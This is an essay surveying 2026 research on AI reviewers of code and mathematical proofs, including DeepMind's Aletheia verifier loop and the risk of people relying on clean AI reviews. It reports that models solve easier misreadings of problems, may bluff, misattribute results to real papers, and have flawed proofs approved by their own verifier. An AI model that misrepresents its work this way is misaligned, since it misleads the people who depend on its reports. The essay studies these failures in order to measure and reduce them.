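Cynthia, Widyasari and colleagues (2026), in *Go Home Copilot, You're Drunk*, studied 54,713 comments by three AI reviewers in 341 popular Python projects. Marking a comment as resolved takes one click and doesn't require changing the code, so resolution rates probably overstate how many comments were useful. Ranking the reviewers by these rates also doesn't compare their quality fairly. Nearly nine-tenths of Codex's resolved comments were about functional defects, compared with 18 per cent of Copilot's, which were more often about documentation or alternative ways to write the code.

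Cynthia and colleagues read 470 discussions to find out why developers leave comments unresolved. In 24 per cent, the developer had accepted the comment but not marked it as resolved. In another 24 per cent, the code was intentional, often because of project constraints that the reviewer could not see. The comment was wrong in 14 per cent. One reviewer, for instance, warned that a change had removed necessary Java setup steps, but those steps had never existed. These proportions may not hold for unresolved comments in general, because only 7 per cent of them received any reply. Across the whole dataset, comments that included a ready-made code change were the most likely to be resolved, and long or complex comments were less likely to be.

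*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 projects up to November 2025. Developers adopted code suggestions from human reviewers more than three times as often as those from AI reviewers. The code grew more in size and complexity after they adopted an AI suggestion than after they adopted a human one.

The gap in adoption exists partly because a person usually knows the project and can choose which changes to review, while an AI reviewer may comment on every change. An AI reviewer could therefore have a low adoption rate and still find many bugs that nobody else would have looked for. To measure that benefit, researchers would have to assign AI review to some changes at random and compare the bugs that remained in changes with and without it.

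In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.8 million changes by AI agents in public data. An identifiable AI product had reviewed 8.8 per cent of them. The reviewer was the same product as the author for about 208,000 changes and a different one for about 45,000.

Three of the four products that both wrote and reviewed code made 58 to 65 per cent more comments, on average, when reviewing their own code, although one might expect fewer if they overlooked their own errors. Most importantly, the number of comments does not measure how many bugs a reviewer missed. A few heavily commented changes also produced most of the difference, and the changes were not comparable. Even a single reviewer's comments varied greatly with the author. CodeRabbit, which only reviews, suggested restructuring the code in 35 per cent of its comments on Claude Code's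 changes and 10.5 per cent of those on Copilot's. The study has no human-written changes for comparison, and two products can run on the same model.

### Aletheia

The errors a critic misses are easier to see in research mathematics, because experts have checked work that a critic approved. *Towards Autonomous Mathematics Research* (Feng, Trinh et al., 2026) describes Aletheia, a Google DeepMind system with three agents. A Generator writes a solution, a Verifier checks it, and a Reviser corrects it. The loop ends when the Verifier approves a solution or the system reaches a limit on attempts. All three agents run on the same Gemini model, so this is self-critique with separate roles.

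Feng and colleagues separated the Verifier because they had noticed that the model missed flaws while writing a solution but recognised them when shown the finished solution without the reasoning behind it. They suggest that training may encourage a model to bluff when it can't find the answer, or that a long chain of reasoning may make a wrong conclusion seem better supported than it is. DeepSeek's researchers saw something similar in their proof generator.

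The published comparisons don't isolate the effect of separating the critic from the generator. On 30 problems at the level of the International Mathematical Olympiad, Aletheia scored 93 per cent and beat Deep Think, an agent using the same base model, at every level of computation tested. But Aletheia also revises its work and can decline to answer. Another comparison was biased in Aletheia's favour because the researchers chose 13 research problems that it had solved. Deep Think solved 8 of them, using about twice as much computation as Aletheia.

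In December 2025, the team ran Aletheia on 700 problems left by the mathematician Paul Erdős that an online database listed as open. The Verifier approved answers to 212. Mathematicians then graded them, with specialists taking over after others had narrowed the pool:

| Mathematicians' judgement | Answers |
|---|---|
| Fundamentally flawed | 137 |
| Correct, but for a reading of the problem that Erdős did not intend | 50 |
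| Correct for the intended problem | 13 |
| Too ambiguous to grade | 12 |

Of the 200 answers that could be graded, 137 (68.5 per cent) were fundamentally flawed and only 13 (6.5 per cent) solved the intended problem. Some of those 13 repeated or cited existing solutions.

A critic can look this poor partly because there are so few correct answers for it to approve. Excluding ambiguous cases, there were 625 problems for which Aletheia returned no correct answer. It returned a flawed answer to 137 of them (22 per cent) and withheld an answer to the other 488. The Verifier therefore saved mathematicians a lot of reading, although nobody reports checking whether it had rejected good proofs for those 488 problems. On the Olympiad-level problems, where correct answers were common, a later version of Aletheia was 96 per cent accurate on the answers it returned.

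Repeating the loop also makes the Verifier more likely to approve a flawed proof at some point. If it wrongly approves one flawed proof in ten, and its errors are independent, there is a 41 per cent chance that it will approve at least one of five flawed proofs.

The 50 answers to the wrong question are closer to a shared blind spot. Feng and colleagues report that the model tends to interpret an ambiguous problem in the way that makes it easiest to solve. The Verifier approved those interpretations, though a specialist would often have seen at once that they were not what Erdős meant. Incorrect citations posed a similar problem. Training the model to use web search greatly reduced the number of invented papers, but the model still attributed results to real papers that did not contain them.

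Aletheia did better a few months later on FirstProof, a set of ten research questions that mathematicians had solved but not yet published in full. *Aletheia tackles FirstProof autonomously* (Feng, Jung and colleagues, 2026) tested two versions of the system. Both answered the same six questions, and by majority expert opinion, one got four right and the other got five. Together they solved all six, but people had to pick the better answer to each. The questions were known to have solutions, so the lower error rate doesn't measure how much the Verifier had improved.

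The approved answers had also passed a final check by Gemini 3 Deep Think, which could rate a proof correct, fixable or wrong. It rejected one answer to one further question. It rated an answer to Question 7 fixable and revised it, but experts found a critical flaw in the revised proof, which used a rule about symmetric shapes without establishing a condition the rule requires.

### Stricter checks on proofs

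One way to catch more of these errors is to check each step separately. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (Sun, 2026) had a model expand every step of a proof and state where each fact in it came from. The proof passed only if every step did. Sun tested this on 21 proofs, mostly from FirstProof, that experts had already judged. Checking each proof as a whole caught 8 of the 10 invalid ones. Checking by steps caught all 10 but failed to approve 3 of the 11 valid ones. In one of those three, the model would not assume a property that specialists in the field take for granted. The sample is small and deliberately difficult, so the method's error rates on ordinary proofs could be quite different.

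A computer can also check the logic of every step exactly if the proof is in a formal language. *Automated Conjecture Resolution with Formal Verification* (Ju, Gao and colleagues, 2026) describes Rethlas, a system in which one agent writes proofs and another checks them, both running on GPT-5.4. The checker looks for skipped steps and unused assumptions, and searches the literature to confirm that cited theorems exist and apply. After it approves a proof, another system, Archon, translates the proof into the formal language Lean so that a program can verify it.

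Using this process, Ju and colleagues solved a problem in commutative algebra that had been open since 2014. Archon had to fill significant gaps in the proof that the checker had approved, so exact checking was useful even though the proof was essentially sound. People still have to confirm that the formal statement matches the original question. If the translation into Lean had repeated Aletheia's misreading, Lean would not have caught its answers to the wrong question.

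### Relying on a clean review

When a reviewer finds nothing wrong, people may stop looking. Trębacz says OpenAI has begun to see developers rely on a clean review as proof that code is safe. The company tracks how many issues still get through and has not found this to be a major problem so far.

Favouring precision makes a clean review less informative, because a reviewer that reports only findings that are probably correct will omit some real bugs. Suppose 100 changes each contain a serious bug, and human reviewers would catch half of them, leaving 50. An AI reviewer that catches 60 per cent, followed by equally careful human review, leaves 20. If people stop checking the changes that the AI passes, 40 bugs remain, which is still fewer than with human review alone. But if the AI catches only 30 per cent and people stop checking, 70 remain, which is more than without the AI.

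Human review seems to be declining where AI writes the code. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated changes in their GitHub sample received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing of the rest. People who took part were often instructing an agent instead of assessing the code themselves.

*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) tracks human review in open-source projects for AI research. People reviewed about 80 per cent of changes with no sign of AI use, and the rate for AI-written changes was typically 8 percentage points lower. That gap disappeared when the researchers weighted the results by contributor, so a few prolific contributors may explain it. Human comments per thousand lines of code fell for both kinds of change.

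None of this establishes over-reliance on the critic. People may review less because a clean AI review has reassured them, which would be over-reliance, but they may also do so because they have more code to get through or because the code is better. At the company that He and colleagues followed, lighter human review caused no measurable harm. To find out whether clean reviews make people less careful, a company could hide the AI's verdict from a random half of its human reviewers and compare how many known bugs each group finds.

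A software company would also need to know how often the changes that its AI reviewer passes without comment contain bugs. Google DeepMind could state how often Aletheia's Verifier had approved a flawed proof because mathematicians examined every answer it passed. A software company can't do that for 100,000 changes a day, but it could have engineers closely examine a small random sample of the changes that passed. If it sampled human-written and AI-written changes separately, it could also see whether more bugs get through when the reviewer and the author are the same model.
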